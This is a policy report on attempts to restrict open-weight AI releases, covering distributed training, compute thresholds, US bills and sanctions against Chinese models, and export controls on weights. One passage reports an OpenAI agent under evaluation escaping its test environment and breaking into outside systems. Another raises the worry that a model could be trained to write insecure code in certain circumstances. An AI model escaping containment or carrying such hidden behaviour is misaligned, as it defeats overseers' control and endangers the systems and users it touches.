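# Restrictions on releasing open-weight AI models, and distributed training as a fallback

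## Open-weight models and the claim that distributed training is the fallback

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large language model has many billions of them. Together with the architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine), they make up the working model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without an account or the developer's knowledge. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT series, stay on servers the developer controls, and users can only send them requests over the internet.

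Most of the strong open-weight models come from a few companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China, and Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Governments have reasons to want to stop some of these releases, and the companies have commercial reasons to stop releasing models themselves. Advocates of distributed training, in which many parties train one model together on machines connected by ordinary internet links, say this method would keep open models coming in either case.

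People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it, but most developers of these models publish the weights without the training code or data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Someone with the weights can run a model and adapt it by further training on new examples (fine-tuning), but producing a new base model to succeed it requires someone to pay for training from scratch, starting from random weights.

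### How a release works, and why nobody can recall it

An open-weight release has five steps. A developer trains the model, decides to publish it, and uploads the files to a hosting platform, most often Hugging Face. Other people then mirror the files by copying them to other sites and private disks. Finally, users run the model on their own hardware or on rented cloud machines.

Months can separate the first step from the third, and a developer may stop in between. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Until the upload, a company can change its mind, risking only its reputation. The developer also picks a licence. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, a survey from June 2026, found that recent models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral used the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Meta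 released Llama under custom terms.

Once a model has been uploaded, its developer may be unable to withdraw it. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the files and put them back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

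Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. This admission carries some weight because Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. A developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit or revoke their access, update its safeguards and shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and points out that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning and share the altered version. If the developer later releases a correction, it reaches only the users who choose to install it.

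Governments still have some control over a model after its weights are published. Hosting platforms can take copies down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones. The largest models also need more computing power than most people own, so many users depend on a cloud company that a government can regulate. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* bases its case for restrictions on this point, naming Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as firms that an American ban could reach. A government can therefore make a published model harder to find and run, but it cannot undo the release.

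### How much computation a model takes

Replacing a lost supply of models means paying for training runs, and the usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of input, a simple estimate serves:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, its tokens count toward D each time.

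The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass computes how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as much work, or four operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to its database, and Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission, both derive the formula this way.

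Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22, FLOP. Dividing this by the speed of the hardware gives the training time. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres, has a theoretical peak near 10^15 FLOP per second at the usual precision, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% of peak as typical of real training. At 40%, one chip would need 1.5 × 10^8 seconds, or nearly five years. A thousand chips would finish in under two days if they could exchange their results fast enough, but achieving that speed is the main technical difficulty in training over the internet.

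Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into parts and uses only some of them for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion at a time would also need about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens, but its files would be ten times as large, and the machines would have to store all 100 billion parameters.

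The formula is rough because it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. Erben and colleagues checked it against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. A more serious limitation is that compute is only a proxy for ability. Methods improve each year, so the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. Lawmakers still use compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, common in legislation, is about 1,700 times the compute in the 10-billion-parameter example.

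### The fallback claim

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes training over the internet as thousands of small data centres or individuals pooling spare computing power for a run that none of them could manage alone. It names Pluralis Research, Prime Intellect and Nous Research as companies that have trained models this way. Large companies do something different when they link several of their own data centres by fast dedicated lines.

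Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, made the case for distributed training as a source of open models in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (October 2024). He argued that open AI "requires at least one megacorp (or state)" willing to keep giving away an expensive base model that everyone else adapts. He expected companies to stop doing this for commercial and legal reasons that did not include a ban. Free releases attract developers, but training costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a company will eventually want a return. He added that as companies move from public to private training data, publishing the weights exposes them to legal liability, which gives them a good excuse to stop.

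Since then, some companies have closed their models, much as Long predicted, but new open models have continued to appear. Meta, for years the best-known publisher of open weights, released its first closed model in April 2026, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* agrees with Long that very few businesses have a financial reason to build open ones. That July, however, Moonshot published Kimi K3, and Mozilla noted that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights during the summer.

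Long considered two other sources and rejected both. One is grants, as with BLOOM, a language model that a coalition of about 1,000 researchers built with institutional support and released in full. Its final training run took 117 days and cost roughly €3 million. Long objects that grant-givers end up deciding what gets built, that they may not have enough computing power for larger runs, and that each grant pays for one model and no successor. The other source is volunteers. Long thinks they will never assemble enough machines, because they bear real costs they can't recover. He pointed to the 16,000 H100 chips that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

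On this reasoning, the only remaining option is pooled training that pays its contributors. Pluralis plans to pay them with a share in a model whose full weights nobody can extract, so the model would not be open-weight in the ordinary sense. Long's argument that open models need a new source does not depend on this design. A distributed run could publish its weights if its participants were willing to go unpaid or had other funding.

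The investor Jake Brukhman made a similar case in July 2026 in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026). He wrote that open models cost enormous sums to build and almost nothing to copy, so their makers subsidise everyone else. He cited three consecutive closed models from Alibaba as a sign that the subsidy is running out, and argued that distributed networks may be "uniquely positioned" to fill the gap. Unlike Long in 2024, he also argued that somebody can sanction or seize a data centre, but not a network of millions of machines spread across the world.

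Brukhman has a financial interest in the outcome as founder and chief executive of CoinFund. Fair Observer printed a note that the firm invests in decentralised AI infrastructure, but the note does not mention Pluralis, whose training run is the article's first example. Long (2025) announced in *A Third Path* that CoinFund and the venture firm USV had led Pluralis's $7.6 million seed round, and Weiss (2025) covered the round for Fortune in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*. Brukhman may still be right when he writes that every major objection has fallen, but his interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, particularly as he concedes in the same article that distributed training is still behind the frontier.

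### Four premises

The claim that distributed training is the fallback depends on four assumptions: that something can stop companies from releasing open-weight models, that nothing else would then fill the gap, that a distributed run can produce a model large enough to be useful, and that whatever stopped the companies would not also stop the distributed run. If any of these is false, distributed training is either unnecessary or ineffective as a fallback.

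Why open-weight releases stop matters more than Long or Brukhman acknowledge. If a company closes its models to make money, its decision binds nobody else, and a distributed training project is still free to publish its own. A law may apply to both the company and the distributed project, or to neither. For example, a government that forbids its own agencies to use a model has not stopped anyone from publishing it.

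Long discussed grants and volunteers but said little about rival companies, or about the models people already have, which they can go on adapting for years. Grants also have more left to offer than he suggests. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. His doubts about size and continuity apply to such projects, but also to distributed runs.

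How large a training run must be to be useful depends on what the model is for. Brukhman places much of his hope in specialised models for fields like biology or materials science, which may well need far less compute than a general frontier model. The claim that a network could train such models is weaker and easier to defend than the claim that it could train a replacement for Kimi K3, and a successful small run is evidence only for the weaker claim.

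Brukhman supports the remaining premise with his remark about seizure. No single building houses a distributed run, but a government could still act against the participants who live in its territory. It could also act against the company that usually writes the software and coordinates the work, such as Pluralis, which was hiring in the United States and Australia in 2025. If the model is to be open, somebody also has to upload it to a host, and a government could act there too. The premise is also at odds with the first one, because a ban wide enough to end all company releases will probably cover a distributed release as well, while a narrow ban leaves other companies free to publish.

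### Five questions to put to any measure

Commentators often describe quite different measures as "banning open models". Five questions separate them.

1. Which act does the measure restrict? It may be training, publishing, exporting, hosting or using. A developer under a publishing ban can still train a model and sell access to it.
2. Whom does it bind? The candidates are the developer, the hosting platform, the cloud company and the user. A duty that falls only on developers leaves a platform free to keep a file online.
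3. Which models does it cover? A law may pick them out by the nationality of the developer, by training compute, or by the result of a safety test. Where compute is the criterion, the formula gives a first answer.
4. How far does its jurisdiction run? The developer, the server and the person downloading can be in three different countries.
5. What happens to copies already downloaded? The law may ignore them, order platforms to delete them, or make it an offence to use them. It cannot bring them back.

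An invented rule shows how the questions work:

> No company established in this country may publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
> A hosting service operating in this country must remove such weights within seven days of an official notice.

The rule restricts publishing and hosting but not training or use, so a domestic company could still build the largest model in the world and offer it as a paid service. The rule's first line applies to domestic companies and its second to hosting services, so it does not cover private individuals, foreign developers, or cloud companies that only rent out machines.

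Whether the rule covers a model depends on its training compute, which has to be calculated. Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers it. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total parameter count but 40 billion active parameters takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same number of tokens. The rule doesn't cover this model, even though it would take up about the same disk space as the dense one.

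A foreign laboratory may upload any model to a foreign server, and residents may download it. If the laboratory uses a platform that operates in the country, the second line applies, but only after a notice, and the files can spread for up to a week. WizardLM 2 spread within a few hours. People who already have the files may keep, run and modify them.

This rule would therefore end large new releases by domestic companies and do little else. Private individuals could still publish a model from a distributed run, because the first line binds only companies, but this exception would be of little use. Above 10^25 FLOP, platforms in the country would have to take the model down on notice, just as they would a foreign company's. Below that threshold the run is legal, but any company with a data centre could also legally release a model of the same size. If the drafters changed "company established"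 to "person" in the first line, the rule would cover individuals too, and a court would have to decide which of several thousand contributors had published the model.

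## Judging whether United States measures against Chinese models would stop their release

The United States can try to stop Americans from using Chinese models, or try to stop Chinese companies from releasing them. American law is much better suited to the first task. It binds people and companies in the United States, and export controls extend it to American goods and technology abroad, but American officials cannot order a Chinese laboratory not to publish a model on a Chinese server. Nearly everything Washington had passed or proposed by December 2026 therefore aims to limit American use. The main exception is a rule on advanced chips, which makes new Chinese models harder to train.

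Two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models in April 2026, and the House Select Committee on China released the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) in November. The full text, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, opens with the finding that these models are already common across the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a news story reposted on Slashdot, and no law prohibits private companies from doing this.

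### A ban on imports

The broadest proposal is S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, days after DeepSeek launched its R1 model. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, and exporting AI technology to China. Its definition of technology covers software, networks and hard drives if they are made or adapted to run AI, so model weights would very probably count.

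The import ban applies to individuals as well as companies. Anyone who wilfully breaks it, or helps someone else break it, would face criminal penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. On its face, the ban covers both a hobbyist who downloads a Chinese model and a platform that supplies it.

It is less clear whether a download counts as an import. The bill defines "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" by reference to existing law, but its definitions section does not define "importation". The Commerce Department would have to settle the question in regulations due within 90 days. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a trade law against importing infringing "articles" did not cover digital files sent over the internet.

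Americans could keep and run the copies they already had, because the ban applies only to importing technology. Anyone could download every Chinese model on Hugging Face during the 180 days. Even afterwards, copying one of those models from an American server would not, on a plain reading, count as importing it. The ban would matter more for later models, since somebody would have to import the first copy.

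Another part of the bill would bar Americans from doing AI research or development with Chinese companies, universities or government bodies, and from transferring "information relating to research" directly from them. A firm that downloaded weights and a technical report from the developer's own page might break this rule even if the download did not count as an import. Organisations could be fined up to $100 million and individuals up to $1 million.

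All of this applies to Americans, and a Chinese company could go on publishing as before. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill risked stifling American innovation and hurting the technical dominance it was meant to protect. The bill had no cosponsors at the start (Inside Global Tech, *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill*, 2025), and PolicySoup's entry on the act (2025) still listed it as being in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends, it will lapse and a member would have to introduce it again.

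### Rules on what the government may use

Congress has passed one ban on using Chinese models, and it covers the military. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual bill that sets military policy, names DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, and forbids the Pentagon to use or acquire their AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the ban as also covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* shows that the ban covers other developers if they appear on certain lists or are subject to foreign influence. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as research or evaluation.

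WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that contractors may not use the tools either. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* specifies that the ban applies while they are performing defence and intelligence contracts, which suggests that a supplier could still run Kimi for its civilian customers. The same act bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025).

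The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would extend the idea to civilian agencies, but in weaker terms. A council of procurement officials would list AI from the same four countries and update the list at least every 180 days. Agencies would only have to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" the listed AI, so an agency could comply by reviewing a model, considering its removal and then keeping it. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) nevertheless summarises the bill as a prohibition, and the heading of the bill's main section uses that word.

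The bill's wording leaves another gap for open-weight models. The list would contain AI "produced or developed by" a foreign adversary, but the agencies' duty applies to AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity. If an American cloud company serves a DeepSeek model from its own machines, the provider is arguably American. Agency heads could also approve exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions. In November 2026 the House committees were still recommending a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work, so the bill had evidently not produced a government-wide rule.

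Government purchasing rules do not bind private users, but they may still influence the market, because a company that sells to the government might prefer to maintain one approved model for all its customers rather than two separate models.

### Penalties for distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. American officials object when a Chinese company distills a closed American model against the owner's terms, and this gives Congress grounds to act whether or not the resulting model is open.

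Representative Bill Huizenga's H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, calls such conduct a "model extraction attack". The term covers querying a closed model without authorisation to build or improve another model, by evading access controls, using fraudulent credentials or breaking terms that forbid training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries or from coordinated accounts. They would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible, and the State Department would publish a list of them.

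A committee of agencies would have to vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. The President could also choose to impose blocking sanctions. The vote is required only for attacks that occur after officials complete their first assessment, so a company that distilled an American model before then could face publicity and sanctions without a vote on listing it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists passage by the full House as pending.

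Senator Bill Hagerty's Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act takes the same approach. His office's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) says it would publicly expose foreign distillers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them. Two Democrats and the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee introduced the bill with him. That committee received it as S. 5252 on 5 August 2026, the last action recorded in GovInfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026).

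Blocking sanctions, the strongest tool in either bill, freeze a company's property in American hands and forbid Americans to deal in it. Hugging Face could hardly keep providing an account to a blocked company, and a business that bought a licence from one would break the law. The developer could still upload to a Chinese platform. A free download from somebody else's mirror is harder to classify, because the emergency powers act the House bill relies on exempts "informational materials", and it is an open question whether weights qualify. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

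H.R. 8283 would penalize only laboratories that had queried American models. The penalties would be the same whether a laboratory released its own model or kept it closed, and releasing a model would not by itself incur them, however capable the model was.

### What the administration considered before and after Kimi K3

The executive branch can also act without a new law. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that officials weighed four steps in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, and it drafted rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese open models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Security agencies considered an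 advisory. Officials who favored light regulation stopped all four, but some of them have since left the government.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the effort, because the model was cheap and matched leading American models in several areas. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through covert, large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for such conduct, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported. Both men aimed their criticism at the alleged theft, and Kratsios defended ordinary distillation and open models in the same statement.

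The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account of the internal debate, which included another option, banning American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. Such a ban might do less than it seems to, because a cloud company can host Kimi K3 using the published weights without dealing with Moonshot, unless the licence requires large commercial users to negotiate an agreement, as some recent Chinese licences do. An order making hosts liable would affect more American use, since it would apply even to hosts that had no contact with the developer. Neither measure would cover people running the model on their own machines.

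American companies split largely according to what they sell. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against them. OpenAI told the paper that open and closed models both have a role, and its co-founder Greg Brockman said he had taken no part in any conversation with the administration about a ban. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and closed laboratories lose customers to those models, so both camps have a commercial interest in how they describe the security risk.

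The administration backed off for now and turned to making American models more competitive. Its framework for voluntary pre-release testing excludes open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text disclaims any restriction on them once they are public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. In an open letter that August, Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership should be judged by the strength of its open ecosystem, not by a single frontier model. Bessent told Congress in September that developing more American open models was key to competing with China, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026).

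The advisory is the only one of the four ideas from 2025 that the government is known to have carried out. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued one jointly in September 2026, and the House committees drew on it for their report. An advisory can discourage companies from using a model, but it has no legal force. The administration had shelved further listings, sanctions and the cloud ban, though it kept the listings and sanctions as threats. The liability order and supply-chain rules had not advanced beyond drafts or discussion.

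### Zhipu and what the Entity List forbids

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu kept publishing models, and in July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company, used its GLM 5.2. Axios writes that listing a laboratory would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but listing Zhipu did not cut off access to its open weights.

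This was possible because the Entity List regulates what Americans send to a listed company. Sending Zhipu any goods, software or technology covered by American export rules requires a licence, whether they travel in a crate or by email. Receiving something from Zhipu does not. An American engineer who wants to work with GLM 5.2 would stand as follows:

| What the engineer does | Does the listing require a licence? |
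|---|---|
| Downloads the weights from Hugging Face | No, because nothing goes to Zhipu |
| Runs or fine-tunes the model on her own machines, or sells a product built on it | No |
| Emails Zhipu an unpublished improvement to its software | Yes, if export rules cover the software, as they usually would |
| Types her employer's unpublished engineering data into Zhipu's own online service | Probably, because the data goes to Zhipu |
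| Pays Zhipu for a commercial licence | Not for the payment itself, though blocking sanctions would forbid it |
| Ships Zhipu a server with Nvidia chips | Yes |

If the engineer posted her improvement publicly instead of emailing it, export controls generally wouldn't apply, because they exempt published material. Other rules may still stop her from using the model. A Pentagon contractor, for example, has to follow section 1532 even if the Entity List rules allow the use.

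A listing therefore hurts Zhipu mainly by cutting it off from American chips and tools. It can also scare off customers. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that officials were relying on procurement rules, the threat of listings and public pressure to get companies to drop Chinese models, and called this "slower and more durable" than a ban. Some cautious companies may well avoid Zhipu, but that is their choice, and they can return to its models without permission.

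### Disclosure and American alternatives

Several proposals would give Americans more information about Chinese models without restricting them. Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and remove barriers to their adoption. The department would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries for data security, accuracy, censorship and safeguards against misuse, and publish a comparison of their cost and performance with those of American models. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September 2026 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026), five days after its introduction (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026). It then needed a vote of the full committee, and even passing that would have left it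 far from law. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The House joint report of 20 November contains 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) highlights the main ones: an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, a systematic programme for evaluating Chinese models, and an AI "bill of materials", which lists the models and other components inside a product. The bill of materials would help a customer who doesn't know that an American company's chatbot runs on a Chinese model.

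Two of the committees' recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models, one from federal contract work and the other from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure ban would go beyond existing purchasing rules, because private companies run much of the country's power and communications. Congress would need to decide which functions are sensitive and whether an adapted or renamed model still counts as Chinese-developed. The recommendations have no legal force, and those that Smalley describes would not stop an ordinary private company from using a Chinese model or a Chinese developer from publishing one.

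### Limits on remote use of chips

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies at an earlier stage, when models are trained. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China because export controls stopped them from importing the hardware. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

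Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). That delay would be consistent with losing about half its computing power, but Moonshot could respond to such a loss by training smaller models at its current pace.

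Even in the worst case the forecast describes, Moonshot would keep releasing models, perhaps one a year, down from two. The rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they publish their weights. It reduces the supply of new Chinese open models more than any other measure in this group, but it doesn't stop the release of models already trained, because uploading them requires no additional advanced chips.

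The measures differ most clearly in whom they bind and how little they do to a release:

| Kind of measure | Example | Who must act or comply | Effect on a Chinese company's release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on import or use | Hawley's S. 321 | Anyone importing into the US | None directly; new models become risky for Americans to obtain | Not passed |
| Ban on import or use | Liability order for hosts | American hosting companies | None directly; fewer American hosts | Considered in 2025, not issued |
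| Purchasing rule | Section 1532 | Pentagon and its contractors | None | In force |
| Purchasing rule | No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | None | Not passed |
| Sanctions and listings | H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act | Americans dealing with named distillers | Could close American platforms to the developer | Not passed |
| Sanctions and listings | Zhipu's Entity List entry | Anyone exporting to Zhipu | None directly; chips harder to buy | In force |
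| Disclosure | Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Commerce Department | None | Not passed |
| Disclosure | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Nobody | None | Issued September 2026 |
| Chip control | Rule on remote use | Suppliers of advanced chips to certain data centres | Slows new models, open or closed | In force |

### The security case and the replies to it

The House committees base their case for acting partly on what Chinese models can do. They report that in September 2026 an American frontier developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. NIST's finding is safer to rely on because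 NIST, unlike the developer, does not compete with Zhipu. However, the finding ranks the model only among open-weight models, so it does not show that the model equals Mythos Preview.

Results also vary between Chinese models. British and American government testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3 that summer and found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. A rule based on nationality would treat both Chinese models alike, even though Kimi K3, which some officials treated as the emergency in July, was the less worrying of the two on this measure.

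The committees estimate that removing the safeguards from a published model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. They cite a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer defences, running on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are evidence of actual harm, and the committees are right to take them seriously.

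It is weaker evidence for restricting American use. An import ban or a purchasing rule will not deter criminals who break into banks, and they can keep using the files they already have. The committees also concede that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it far harder to trace than equipment. That would make a ban hard to enforce. Large cloud companies would probably comply, so a ban could remove most open commercial use while leaving much of the criminal use in place.

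Restrictions might hurt defenders more than attackers. The technology companies that lobbied against restrictions argued that open models speed up cyber defence, and Nvidia's alliance for open security tools grew to more than 230 members. A security team can run an open model on its own machines without sending details of an attack to an outside company. An aide to the House investigation accepted part of this argument and told reporters that the committees were asking whether "cyber defenders" had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones. A good American open model would meet the need, but the committees found that the United States lacks a competitive one at the price and performance the market demands.

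A more specific worry about origin is that a developer could train a model to behave harmfully in ways its users might not notice, such as writing insecure code in certain circumstances. The committees found only that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ" in ways that ordinary evaluations "may not detect". If that is true, testing cannot fully show that a Chinese model is safe. This is an argument for keeping such models out of weapons systems and power grids, but a poor one for banning all private use, since many private tasks are harmless even if the model is flawed.

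Officials could test all models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and restrict those that fail, regardless of where they come from. American models can cause harm too. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's, as Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recounts. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. A common test would also catch a dangerous open model from a country not on any list of restricted countries, though a foreign developer could decline to submit its model before release.

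Common testing does not address the committees' fear that Americans will come to depend on Chinese models. The committees compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that Chinese developers are selling below cost with state support, that some have begun to tighten their licences, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

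The comparison only partly holds, because a downloaded model, unlike network equipment, does not need parts or updates from its maker. Its users still depend on new models being released, since old ones gradually fall behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, American companies would lose access only to future models and would have time to switch. A ban on American use would force them to stop using Chinese models immediately.

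## Judging whether export controls could stop weights from being published

American officials have far more power over laboratories at home than over those in China. Export controls restrict what people in the United States may send abroad, and a public upload makes a model available worldwide. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

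A lawyer clearing an upload would first check whether the regulations cover the weights and whether uploading them counts as an export. If so, the lawyer would look for an exclusion, then check whether Commerce could require a licence anyway.

### Whether the regulations cover the weights

The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sensitive items have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on a published list. Most other American items are classed as EAR99. Exporters can send these to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or companies on the Entity List. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, reads the 2018 Act as authorising controls on dual-use technologies like commercial AI, and treats open-source software as a complication.

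Weights had their own entry on the list for less than two years. In its last days, the Biden administration created ECCN 4E091, a computer technology entry, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, and exporters needed a licence to send them to any country unless an exception applied. BIS chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

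According to another firm, Faegre Drinker, fine-tuning counted toward the compute total, but collecting and curating the training data did not. A company that trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 10^25 would have exceeded the threshold, with a total of 1.05 × 10^26. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the controls did not necessarily cover the model's architecture and supporting code.

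BIS concentrated on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Architectures are often public, and a competitor can reverse-engineer one more easily than it can train new weights. A thief can also copy stolen weights anywhere immediately. BIS wanted the weights of the strongest American models stored abroad only under strict security, but it put no new limits on foreigners who used those models through an app or API.

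Open-weight models needed no licence. BIS described this as its general practice and cited a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, which had recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had passed 10^26 FLOP. Restricting those closed models would do little good, since anyone could download a better open one.

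The scope of the control therefore depended on what other companies published, including companies in China. Given the four-month gap that Mozilla measured in September 2026, a leading closed model would have become exempt about four months after its release. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, correctly objects that the rule covered only a narrow class of models and left most open development unrestricted, but requiring a licence for files already on public websites would have protected very little.

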